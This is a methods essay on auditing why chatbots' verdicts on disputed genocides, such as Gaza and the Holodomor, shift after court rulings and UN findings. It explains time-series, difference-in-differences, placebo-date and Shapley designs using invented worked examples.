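The Holodomor, the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine, killed millions. Historians and governments disagree about whether Stalin's government intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group. The dispute over Gaza is also about intent, so an instruction to avoid verdicts on disputed genocides should affect a chatbot's answers about both. Its verdict rate on the Holodomor may also be near the middle, with room to rise or fall.

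But no historical case is completely free of news. Ukraine commemorates the Holodomor on the fourth Saturday of November. In 2026 that is the 28th, nine days after the Myanmar judgment, so a chatbot with search may find new articles about it just when the researcher needs a stable comparison. The famine in Soviet Kazakhstan, from the same period as the Holodomor, gets much less press and could serve as a second control.

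A control question should share as many influences as possible with the Gaza question, except the ruling. Historical cases are imperfect controls because an operator's ban on verdicts about current conflicts will change answers about Gaza but not answers about the 1930s. The question about the earlier debate over Gaza helps, though a chatbot may still mention later events.

Researchers can't always run models at temperature zero, as the election study did. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. This limitation matters little, since temperature zero hides the verdict rate.

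### Interrupted time series

With repeated measurements, a researcher can compare the answers after a ruling with the path they were already on. The usual method is an interrupted time series, which *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) applies to the release of two AI products. In one common form, the model for a verdict rate is

Y = a + b·T + c·D + d·P

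where Y is the verdict rate and T is the number of weeks since the study began. D is 0 before the ruling and 1 from then on, and P is the number of weeks since the ruling, or 0 before it. So b is the trend before the ruling, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

In an invented example, the verdict rate on Gaza starts at 22% and rises by one point a week. The ruling comes in week 8, when the trend alone would have brought the rate to 30%. The measured rate is 40%, so the jump is 10 points. Someone who compared week 8 with the average of the previous eight weeks, 25.5%, would report a jump of 14.5 points and count part of the old trend as an effect of the ruling. If d is −2, the jump shrinks by two points a week and is gone after five weeks.

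How long a change lasts gives a hint about its cause. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), 174 of 304 estimates of writing style departed significantly from their projected path after chatbots became widely available, but vocabulary often did so without a lasting change in its trend. A ruling that reaches a chatbot through search might cause a similar temporary departure, as news coverage peaks and other pages replace it. A change caused by new weights would usually last until the next update. This hint is weak because a company can also reverse a prompt edit within days, as xAI did in July 2025.

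The event date for a time series can be hard to choose. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a writing tool that the platform tested for about six months before its full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as the event because it gave a sharp dividing line. A court judgment has an exact date, but the court announces that date in advance, and articles anticipating the result appear earlier. Measurements from the last few days before a judgment may therefore already include some of its effect.

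The measurements also have to be close together. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to a model used in ChatGPT, and the company switched it to a new model on 24 November 2026, five days after the Myanmar judgment. A researcher who measured only on 18 and 25 November could not tell whether the answers changed before or after the switch. Daily measurements would give five or six days of answers between the judgment and the switch.

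Cen and colleagues note that one day's answers were highly correlated with the next day's, and sometimes identical, so 60 days of data provide less information than 60 independent samples. Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. The study of headlines fitted 350 regressions. If one coefficient in each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 17 or 18 would look significant even if nothing had changed. A researcher should therefore choose the main question and the main chatbot before the ruling.

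### Difference-in-differences

An interrupted time series can't separate a ruling from anything else that happened on the same day. Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by subtracting the change in a control question. In another invented example, a researcher measures two verdict rates shortly before and shortly after a ruling on Gaza:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
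| Gaza | 22% | 41% | +19 points |
| Holodomor | 48% | 54% | +6 points |

estimated effect = (41 − 22) − (54 − 48) = 13 points

The 6-point rise for the Holodomor reflects whatever made the chatbot more likely to call events genocide in general. The remaining 13 points are specific to Gaza, but the ruling didn't necessarily cause them. A system prompt edit about Gaza or retraining on questions about the Middle East could also have produced them.

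Subtracting a control makes the estimate less precise because the control also varies randomly. With 200 answers in each of the four cells, the 95% interval for the 19-point rise runs from 10 to 28 points, while the interval for the 13-point estimate after subtracting the control runs from just below zero to 26. Detecting a true 13-point effect 80% of the time would take about 420 answers per cell. Averaging four similar controls, with 200 answers each, would narrow the interval to between 3 and 23 points.

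The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two verdict rates would have changed by the same number of points without the ruling. Suppose the rate for Gaza had been rising by two points a week for months while the rate for the Holodomor was flat. If the two measurements were five weeks apart, 10 of the 13 points would come from the old trend.

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares two groups of authors before and after ChatGPT's release, and checks how the gap between them changed from year to year before the release. A researcher could do the same with weekly verdict rates before a news event. Similar trends before the event make it more believable that the trends would have stayed similar without it, but they can't prove that they would have.

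If no single control matches Gaza's earlier trend, a weighted mixture of several, called a synthetic control, might. The petition study used this method alongside the other two, and the results were consistent.

A control question with a verdict rate near 0% or 100% causes a different problem, because the estimated effect then depends heavily on whether change is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose the researcher had used Rwanda as the control, and its verdict rate rose from 96% to 98%. Subtracting those two points from Gaza's 19-point rise leaves an effect of 17 points. But the rate for Rwanda had almost no room to rise, and its odds of a genocide verdict, p / (1 − p), roughly doubled, from 24 to 49. If the odds for Gaza had doubled in the same way, its verdict rate would have reached about 37% without any ruling, leaving an effect of only 4 or 5 points.

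The same calculation with the Holodomor gives an effect of nearly 15 points, close to the original 13, so controls with middling verdict rates are much safer. The odds for Rwanda are also very uncertain, because at a rate of 98%, only four of 200 answers lack the verdict. Settled cases like Rwanda are therefore more useful for detecting faults than for subtraction.

The ruling may also affect the control, a problem researchers call spillover. A judgment about how to prove genocidal intent could influence what chatbots write about the Holodomor, because intent is disputed there too. If the judgment caused the whole 6-point rise, subtracting that rise removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, and 13 points is too low. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* has the same limitation. Both groups of authors had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison shows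 how much their changes differed, not how ChatGPT affected either group.

Spillover also makes answers about the Rohingya a bad control for answers about Gaza around the Myanmar judgment, because commentators linked the two cases immediately. The question about Iraq is a safer control. If the verdict rate on the Holodomor also rises with search off, new web pages can't fully explain the rise.

### Placebo dates

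To find out how often this method would report an effect when there was none, a researcher can run it on dates without a ruling. These are called placebo dates. The researcher takes, say, 20 dates from the months before the ruling, treats each as if it were the event, and calculates the difference-in-differences every time. If four of the 20 give an effect of 13 points or more in either direction, the real date is not unusual:

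p = (4 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.24

If none of the 20 does, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The dates should be far enough apart that they don't share the same measurements, so 20 of them may require a year of data. Before seeing the results, the researcher should also exclude dates with other major news about Gaza.

In the election study, the three steps appeared within 113 days. A ruling on a randomly chosen day would have had a 19% chance of falling within three days of a step (21 / 113). Without this check, the researcher might then have credited the ruling with a change that came from an alias, an unknown update or a script.

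Known dates of model changes are also useful. OpenAI's changelog lists changes to the model behind chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A researcher who had been collecting answers through that alias since the spring could calculate how much the gap between Gaza and the Holodomor changed on each of the first three dates. If it typically changed by 10 to 15 points, events in The Hague would not be needed to explain a 13-point change after 24 November.

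## Changing one cause at a time and dividing the total shift

Placebo dates and control questions can show that a jump in the verdict rate is unusual, but they can't show how much each cause contributed when several occurred close together. In November 2026, for example, news of the Myanmar judgment and a new model behind OpenAI's chat-latest alias came five days apart. To separate such effects, a researcher can rebuild the chatbot's old and new versions from saved parts and swap the parts one at a time.

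### Eight combinations

The web pages, system prompt and weights can each be old or new, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In a factorial design, the researcher asks all eight the same questions, in random order over the same hours, and keeps the temperature, the stated date and every other setting the same.

In an invented example, a chatbot's verdict rate on Gaza rises from 20% to 50% between two dates. The eight combinations give these rates:

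| Web pages | System prompt | Weights | Verdict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 20% |
| New | Old | Old | 45% |
| Old | New | Old | 15% |
| Old | Old | New | 30% |
| New | New | Old | 30% |
| New | Old | New | 65% |
| Old | New | New | 25% |
| New | New | New | 50% |

Running only the top four rows and the last one would make the three causes seem to act independently. Starting from the old version, new pages add 25 points, the new prompt takes away 5 and new weights add 10, which sum to the total shift of 30.

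The other rows show that the effect of each change depends on what else has changed. New pages raise the rate by 25 points when nothing else is new, by 15 when the prompt is also new, by 35 when the weights are also new, and by 25 when both are new. The new prompt lowers the rate by 5 points with old pages and by 15 with new ones. New weights raise it by 10 points with old pages and by 20 with new ones.

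An interaction is a case where the effect of one change depends on whether another has been made. Its size is easy to calculate from four rows:

pages and weights: 65 − 45 − 30 + 20 = +10 points

pages and prompt: 30 − 45 − 15 + 20 = −10 points

The prompt and the weights don't interact with each other. The other two interactions happen to cancel, so the shortcut gave the right total.

### What to save beforehand

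A researcher who wants to fill in the whole table needs to have kept:

- several sets of the pages the chatbot retrieved on each date, with their full text;
- both system prompts, complete, in the version the company used with search on;
- the names of both snapshots, and access to them;
- the exact questions, tool settings and coding rules;
- live answers from the product itself on both dates.

The live answers are a check on the reconstruction. If the product gave a verdict 20% of the time on the earlier date but the rebuilt old version gives one 35% of the time, part of the reconstruction is missing or wrong.

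Four of the eight combinations use the old weights, so the researcher has to run them before the company retires that snapshot. If the new model wrote the search queries on the later date, the pages it found reflect both the new weights and the changed web. Running the old snapshot with live search that day, and saving the pages it finds, avoids mixing the two.

### How causes interact

A newer model may search more often than the one it replaces. To preserve this difference in a test, the researcher can give each model a substitute search tool that returns the saved pages whenever the model requests a search. In the example, under the old prompt, replacing old pages with new ones raises the verdict rate by 50 points in the runs that read them. The same change adds 25 points overall for the old model, which searches in half its runs, and 35 points for the new model, which searches in 70%.

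Pasting the saved pages into every input, as in an ordinary replay, would hide this interaction.

The prompt's effect can also depend on the retrieved pages. Grok's July 2025 instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased would probably matter more when half of the pages report a new UN finding than when none do. In the example, a researcher who tested the new prompt only on old pages would report an effect of 5 points, but its effect on the new pages is 15 points.

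There is some evidence that product changes and the state of the web interact. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots had added web search, become less cautious, and become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news. Unreliable pages can mislead a chatbot only if it reads them, so adding search made the state of the web matter more. But NewsGuard compared products from different dates, with different models and a different web, so its finding doesn't show how much each contributed.

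### The Shapley division

People who ask why a chatbot changed its answer often want a number for each cause. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to calculate these numbers, using examples such as a fall in a retailer's average stock level. The method replaces the old parts of a system with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much the result moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which parts have already changed, so the method averages each part's effect over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game.

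Three causes can change in six orders:

| Order of change | Pages | Prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, prompt, weights | +25 | −15 | +20 |
| Pages, weights, prompt | +25 | −15 | +20 |
| Prompt, pages, weights | +15 | −5 | +20 |
| Prompt, weights, pages | +25 | −5 | +10 |
| Weights, pages, prompt | +35 | −15 | +10 |
| Weights, prompt, pages | +25 | −5 | +10 |
| **Average** | **+25** | **−10** | **+15** |

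Every row sums to 30, so the averages do too. In general, for n causes,

share of cause j = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B and j) − v(B)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, B is the set of causes that come before j in a given order, and v is the change in the verdict rate from the all-old version once those causes have changed.

The interactions give the same result. Each cause's share is the effect it has by itself plus half of its interaction with each other cause. The prompt's share is −5 plus half of its −10 interaction with the pages, or −10. The weights' share is 10 plus half of their +10 interaction with the pages, or 15. The pages' share is their own 25, since their halves of the two interactions, −5 and +5, cancel. An interaction among all three causes would be split three ways, but this example has none.

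Budhathoki and colleagues set out four conditions that only the Shapley division meets. The shares add up to the total. Two causes that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets zero. Finally, shares calculated separately for two quantities add up to the shares for their sum. A share can be negative, as the prompt's is here. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same division to changes in a model's error when the data it works on change.

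A cause can change the answers a great deal and still get a share of zero. This could happen if a prompt raised the verdict rate by 10 points with the old weights and lowered it by 10 with the new ones.

With 200 answers in each combination, or 1,600 in all, each of the three shares has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. Interactions are less certain. Even after averaging over both prompts, the interval for the interaction between pages and weights runs from 1 to 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, the midpoint of that interval, a study needs about 320 answers per combination. The real margins are wider, because answers that share a set of pages aren't independent.

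### Why the shares are disputable

The pages and the weights produce their extra 10 points only when both are new. Giving half to each is a convention, and the eight rates don't support it over any other split. A critic of the company could attribute all 10 points to the new weights and say that the weights added 20, while the company could attribute them all to the new pages and say that the weights added 10.

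Choosing one order in advance is a systematic alternative to averaging over orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) compares the two methods using a company's revenue, which is the number of units sold times the average price. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) starts with a fixed order. It writes the total shift as the all-new result minus the all-old one and splits that difference into three successive terms.

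For a chatbot, the actual order of the changes is an obvious choice because it matches what users saw, but that order often depends on accidents of timing. Suppose the pages changed in September, the prompt in October and the weights in November, shifting the answers by +25, −15 and +20 points. If the operator had rewritten the prompt a week before the news instead of a month after it, this method would attribute 15 points to the pages instead of 25, although the final chatbot would be identical.

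Even the Shapley shares depend on when the researcher measures. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) proves that the shares for two successive periods need not add up to the shares for the whole. In the invented example, measuring at the end of September, when only the pages have changed, gives the pages 25 points for the first period. In the second period the rate rises from 45% to 50%, and the division gives the prompt −15 points and the weights +20. Without the September measurement, the prompt gets −10 and the weights +15. The chatbot behaved the same way in both cases, so neither pair of numbers can be the true contribution of the prompt and the weights.

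This objection is right, and it applies to any rule that forces an interaction into separate shares. The best reply is to publish all eight rates and say which comparison answers which question:

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would the new pages have done if the company had changed nothing? | 20% to 45% | +25 points |
| How would the current product answer if it still had the old pages? | 50% to 25% | 25 points lower |
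| How would it answer today under the old prompt? | 50% to 65% | 15 points higher |
| How would it answer today with the old weights? | 50% to 30% | 20 points lower |
| How far did the company's two changes together move the answers, given the new pages? | 45% to 50% | +5 points |

These answers don't have to agree or add up, because they are not estimates of one underlying share. The company's two changes together add 5 points with the new pages and also 5 with the old ones (20% to 25%), so the example gives a clear split of 25 points for the web and 5 for the company. How to divide those 5 points between the prompt and the weights, which moved the answers in opposite directions, is open to dispute.

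### Full Fact and the two companies

Outsiders have to run these combinations through an API, while most people use a website or an app. In August 2026, this difference became the main point of a dispute between Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the companies whose models it had tested.

From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. They used APIs to query three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, many about faked or mislabelled images.

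The trial is also a small test of web retrieval, because Full Fact knew exactly when an important new page would appear. Every model that had labelled a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave the correct answer after the fact check came out. Two Gemini models still labelled a fake image of the Earth as real after Full Fact had debunked it. With so few answers per question, some of these results could be due to chance, though several corrected answers cited the new article.

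OpenAI replied that testing the API was not the same as testing the typical consumer ChatGPT, and that many prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second objection would not apply to a plain question about genocide. Google complained that the test used out-of-date models and "a developer channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI". It said the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it tried them on the Gemini website. X did not respond.

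The API and the product can differ, as the companies say, but Google's own test doesn't show that its website would have done better on the day. Google ran the test after Full Fact had contacted the company and published its fact checks, so the access route, the available web pages and possibly the model all changed at once. Full Fact had already seen models' API answers become correct when only the pages were known to have changed.

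Full Fact defended its choice of models by saying that it can't tell which version people get in apps, so it sampled three. It also queried ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a particular model, so the weights may have changed between the answers before and after each article. Google's and OpenAI's objections would be stronger if the companies published which snapshot and prompt their consumer products were using on a given day.

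### How large the gap is

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the website and the closest matching API model. They used nine standard tests and repeated every question five times. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 5.0 points, slightly more than the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the API.

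The average combines small and large gaps between the two routes. They differed by 0.3 points on school science questions but by nearly 12 on a test of moral judgment, and by 28 on that test for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test describes a personal quarrel from each side in turn and records how often the chatbot avoids agreeing with the narrator. "Is this genocide?" is closer to a moral judgment than to a science question, so the gap may be large there too, though nobody seems to have measured it.

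Web search can't explain most of the gap between website and API scores, because the researchers switched off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search. For five of the chatbots, they also added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests, but the average absolute gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. On the moral test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68% on the website and 79% through the API. Adding the circulated prompt widened that gap by raising the API score to 88%. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

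The direction of the gap between website and API isn't predictable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API models that OpenAI provides for evaluating it, using 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and the website was worse. The study had only 14 conversations for each model and route, but the reversal fits other results. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on psychological questionnaires and found the API versions less hostile than the websites, although one might expect companies to restrict their websites more.

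A researcher therefore can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later result, because the gap can change when the model is updated, and model updates are one of the causes under study.

### A bridging sample

A bridging sample is a set of questions put to both the consumer product and the API at the same time, to check whether the API results hold for the product. Researchers could collect one using methods from the two studies of ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues opened new accounts with paid subscriptions and used temporary chats. Wang and colleagues also used new accounts, switched off memory and started a new chat for every question. Their software waited until the website and the API were both ready, then submitted each question to both within seconds. They have released the software, but a company's terms of service may restrict this kind of automation.

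In a study of a ruling, search should be on in both places or off in both. The researcher needs one bridging sample from before the ruling and another from after it, and can't collect the first once the ruling is out.

Suppose that in the running example the API versions give 20% and 50%, while the website gives 26% before and 48% after. The website's rate rose by 22 points and the API's by 30. With 200 answers in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from −5 to 21, so the two rates may have changed by the same amount. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 1,300 answers per group. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace, collecting 1,300 answers takes a little over a day.

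If the discrepancy is real, the researcher should report it as unexplained and not shrink each Shapley share by a quarter to fit the product's smaller rise. Doing so assumes that the website weakens every cause in the same proportion, but it may have a filter that acts only on the new pages, or a prompt that the API version lacked.

Testing several accounts is better than testing one, because a new prompt may have reached only some users. If a quarter of accounts have it, there is a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that none of five accounts chosen at random will have it. Wang and colleagues found no reliable differences in accuracy between accounts, but they compared only three per provider. Accuracy varied most between ChatGPT accounts, from 91% to 94%.

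### When only the company can restore the old version

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of chatbots that give health advice, notes that researchers can imitate some consumer settings through an API but can't fully reproduce them. Reproducing a past version is even harder if the company has retired the snapshot or never published the full prompt.

If the old snapshot is gone, the researcher may still be able to recover part of the table by running the four combinations with new weights. In the example, these give 30%, 65%, 25% and 50%, which is enough to show how the pages and the prompt affect the current model's answers. To estimate the effect of the new weights, however, the researcher has only the website's live answers from the earlier date. Subtracting the website's 26% from the 30% for new weights with old pages and the old prompt gives 4 points, whereas the complete experiment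 gave 10. The 6-point difference comes from the gap between the website and the API, which this subtraction mixes with the effect of retraining.

Real events sometimes provide the data for another row. Between 19 and 24 November 2026, answers from OpenAI's chat-latest alias with search on combined news of the Myanmar judgment with the weights that OpenAI was about to replace. Anyone who saved those answers has a record of new pages with old weights, even if that model becomes unavailable.

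The company could run the experiment much better because it can load the old weights if it kept them, add the exact prompt and filters, and feed in the pages its software retrieved at the time. But a company that runs the experiment alone can choose the questions or publish only the comparison that suits it. Outsiders could reduce this risk by writing the questions and coding rules in advance, provided the company agrees to publish all eight rates.

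They would still have to trust that the "old" version was the old one. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which reports on asking leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, argues for independent auditors who have access to the companies' systems but aren't embedded in the companies. Such an auditor could check the stored weights and prompts against their dates and watch the eight combinations run. The search results are the most likely to be missing, because the company may not have saved them either.

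## Three rulings as test cases

Each of the four causes would change a chatbot's answers differently, so a researcher can write down the expected patterns before a ruling and compare them with the answers given afterward.

| Cause | When the answers change | Search off | Bare API call | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web retrieval | Within days of the ruling, with new sources cited | No change | No change unless the call includes a search tool | Mostly no change |
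| Newer training data | When a model trained on later text comes out, usually months after the ruling | Change | Change, once the call uses the new model | Little change |
| System prompt edit | Suddenly, on any date | Change, unless the edit concerns searching | No change | Change only where the same instruction applies |
| Other weight changes | At a release or an unannounced update | Change | Change, if the call uses the same new weights | Often change too |

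Some patterns fit two rows. A new release often combines newer training data with other weight changes, and dated probes and the briefing test help separate the two.

A system prompt edit can look like retrieval. If an operator adds a sentence about a judgment to the prompt, the product starts to report the judgment within days, while answers from the API without that prompt stay the same. Researchers can distinguish the edit from retrieval by turning search off in the product, because the added sentence stays in the input. This check fails if the edit was an instruction to search more often. The answers would then change only with search on and would cite new pages, just as they would if the web had changed, so the researcher would have to compare the number of searches before and after.

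How long a change lasts can also mislead readers about its cause. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI was rolling back a version of o4-mini on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. If a court had ruled that week, a brief jump in the verdict rate could have come from the news coverage or from the withdrawn version.

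Companies also change settings that fit none of the four rows. OpenAI records that in January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered, and that it lowered one of the settings by mistake, which it corrected on 4 February. A model that reasons for less time may run fewer searches, so its answers about a recent ruling could change even if its weights, its prompt and the web stayed the same.

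### January 2024: the ICJ order on Gaza

A few weeks before the ICJ order, probably in December 2023, the GDELT Project asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot whether Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza. The project, which monitors news around the world, collected three answers from each. It didn't ask about genocide, but the answers are a useful baseline for comparing chatbots with and without live web access.

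Only Bing used current sources. All three of its answers reported accusations against Israel, and two opened by calling the allegations "credible". It cited Amnesty International and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, among others. ChatGPT replied that both Israel and Hamas had been accused of war crimes but didn't discuss the current war, which had begun after its knowledge cutoff. By GDELT's count, Claude refused once and reported outside accusations against Israel twice, in terms general enough to fit earlier wars in Gaza. Bard refused every time.

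Live search did not guarantee current information. Bing's third answer relied partly on accusations from "an 11-day war in May". That war took place in 2021, but the answer didn't give the year, so a reader could easily have thought the accusations were new.

GDELT also asked who had caused the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, and only Bing answered. Although Bing had the same kind of web access each time, two of its three answers left the cause open, while the third described a failed rocket launch from within Gaza as more likely than an Israeli airstrike.

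Three answers per question are far too few to measure a rate, since three out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. The chatbots also differed in their weights and system prompts as well as in web access. GDELT describes ChatGPT as having no current information, but paying subscribers could already let it browse the web, so GDELT presumably tested the free version.

If retrieval had been the only cause, Bing's answers should have started to mention the order within days of 26 January 2024, while those of free ChatGPT and Claude stayed the same. Bard's answers would also have stayed the same if it kept refusing to answer, whatever its search engine could find.

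But other changes happened around the time of the order. OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January, the day before it. The previous version's training data ended in April 2023 and the new one's in December 2023, so a developer who switched moved to a model trained on text about the first weeks of the war. Google replaced Bard with Gemini in February. Outlook India notes that the ICJ also ruled that month on its jurisdiction in the genocide case between Ukraine and Russia, and issued further orders on Gaza in March and May. A chatbot that searched for "ICJ genocide ruling" in mid-February could have found pages about the Ukraine case instead of the Gaza one.

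Most models from that time are no longer available. According to endoflife.date's *openai api models*, a community-edited list of release and shutdown dates, OpenAI's API now offers no text-generating model from before the order. The oldest one left, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024.

Claude Opus 3 comes close to the right period. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and says its training data ends in August 2023, so it learned nothing about the war from training. Anyone can also run open-weight models from 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2.

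A researcher could give one of these models archived news pages from 25 January and then from 27 January. The difference between its answers would show how a model of that time could have responded to the order. Llama 2 would need short extracts, because it accepts only about 4,000 tokens.

This replay can't recover what users of Bing or ChatGPT read that week, because outsiders have no copy of the search results, the system prompts or the retired weights. Some answers remain in users' chat histories, but the users who share theirs with researchers are not a random sample, and each of them asked the question in their own words.

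### September 2025: the UN Commission's report

Much else that could have changed answers about Gaza happened in the months around the Commission's report.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Possible effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem concludes that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza | A finding for chatbots with search to report |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | New weights in ChatGPT |
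| 31 August | The International Association of Genocide Scholars passes a resolution with the same conclusion | A second finding to report |
| 12 September | OpenAI revises its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave | Fewer refusals, once models follow the new text |
| 16 September | The UN Commission publishes its report | A third finding to report |
| 29 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New weights in Claude |
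| 3 October | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 Instant and keeps the name | New weights in ChatGPT |
| 27 October | OpenAI revises the Model Spec again | Possibly more reliance on search results |
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | New weights in ChatGPT |

Revising the Model Spec does not by itself change a model's weights, and OpenAI doesn't say when its models began to follow the new text. The September revision replaced the earlier style of refusal with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make answers near its safety limits more helpful. The October revision lets models give tool output implicit authority in some cases. Search results are tool output, so a model trained on that rule might defer to them more, although the rule mainly concerns instructions.

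In an invented example, a chatbot's verdict rate on Gaza rises from 20% in mid-July to 45% in mid-October. Weekly measurements would show a rise of 4 points after the B'Tselem report, 9 after the release of GPT-5, 3 after the scholars' resolution, 6 after the Commission's report and 3 after the October retraining. Someone with only the July and October figures might attribute all 25 points to the Commission's report, although at most 6 directly followed it.

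A narrower window removes most of these events. Between 9 and 23 September, the only other entry in the table is the Model Spec revision. But the scholars' resolution was then about two weeks old, and articles on the Commission's report often mentioned earlier findings, so a chatbot that retrieved such an article received several findings at once.

Editing the saved pages can separate them. The researcher prepares four versions of the pages from late September: one with both findings, one with only the Commission's, one with only the scholars' and one with neither. Neutral text of the same length replaces whatever the researcher cuts. Suppose the verdict rates for one fixed snapshot are:

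| | Without the scholars' resolution | With the scholars' resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Commission's report | 30% | 37% |
| With the Commission's report | 41% | 44% |

The Commission's report adds 11 points by itself but only 7 when the pages already contain the resolution. The 7-point figure is closer to what happened, because the resolution was already public when the report came out. Adding the B'Tselem report would double the number of versions to eight and might shrink the Commission's effect further.

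A group with search turned off also helps, because no model on sale that September could have been trained on the report. If that group's verdict rate rose between 9 and 23 September, the report could not have caused the rise unless the operator put it into the prompt.

The October update needs a separate comparison. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress, a change unrelated to genocide. From 3 October, ChatGPT also sent messages showing acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. Someone who wrote about relatives killed in Gaza might therefore have reached a different model after that date, while someone who asked a plain legal question did not. Researchers could detect this difference by asking test questions with and without a personal message. ChatGPT told users which model was active if they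 asked, so researchers could have recorded the model with each answer.

The Claude models released that autumn can't have learned of the report in training either, if the dates on the help page are right. Anthropic says the training data ends in July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and in August 2025 for Opus 4.5. The page sometimes gives the reliable cutoff instead of the training cutoff, so a few questions about events with known dates should be used to confirm that Opus 4.5's training data ends before the report. If it does, a jump in Claude's verdict rate at one of these releases would point to earlier news in the training data, such as the July findings, or to other training.

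Researchers need later models to study the effect of training on the report. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 has training data up to January 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026 and gpt-5.6 as an alias for it. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, with search off and the briefing test added, would cover the period in which the report appeared, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

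OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and endoflife.date lists its API shutdown for 11 December 2026. GPT-5 Chat, the API's version of ChatGPT's everyday model, has been unavailable since July. A researcher who wants to run the edited pages on the September weights therefore has until 10 December and can use only the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### November 2026: the Myanmar judgment

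The Myanmar judgment is the clearest test of the three. It changed the legal status of the Rohingya question on a single day without changing that of the Gaza question. It also came too late to be in the training data of the current Claude models or OpenAI's newest ones. *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a page in the software directory TrustList based on OpenAI's documentation, gives a training cutoff of 1 June for GPT-6.2 Sol and a date two weeks earlier for the larger GPT-6.2 Astra.

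The basic design asks two questions in the same wording before and after 19 November: "Has Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya?" and "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" It asks each with search on and with search off, in the consumer product and through the API. The causes then predict the following:

| Cause | Rohingya question | Gaza question |
|---|---|---|
| Web retrieval | With search on, answers report the judgment within days | With search on, some answers mention the judgment or commentary on it, and the verdict rate may move a little |
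| The judgment added to the system prompt | The product reports the judgment even with search off | Little change, unless the model applies the news to Gaza |
| A new prompt rule against verdicts | Verdicts fall, but only in the product | Verdicts fall, but only in the product |
| Newer training data | No change until a model trained on later text comes out, then a change with search off too | A change at the same release is possible, because the later text also covers Gaza |
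| Other weight changes | The verdict rate moves at a release, but answers with search off still don't report the judgment | The verdict rate moves at the same release |

The verdict rate alone would be a poor measure for the Rohingya question. The US government had already called the army's campaign genocide in 2022, so some chatbots may have answered "yes" in nearly every run before the judgment. The researcher should also count how many answers report the judgment correctly.

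Lesser-known parts of the ruling make good markers for this. Outlook India reports that Myanmar must submit a report on reparation within two years. The judges also found that it had broken their 2020 order to preserve evidence and had failed to prevent likely acts of genocide by civilians who joined the attacks. Human Rights Watch adds that Myanmar must give assurances that it won't repeat its violations. A model is unlikely to guess the two-year deadline, so if a chatbot states it correctly with search supposedly off, text from after 19 November must have entered the input or the weights.

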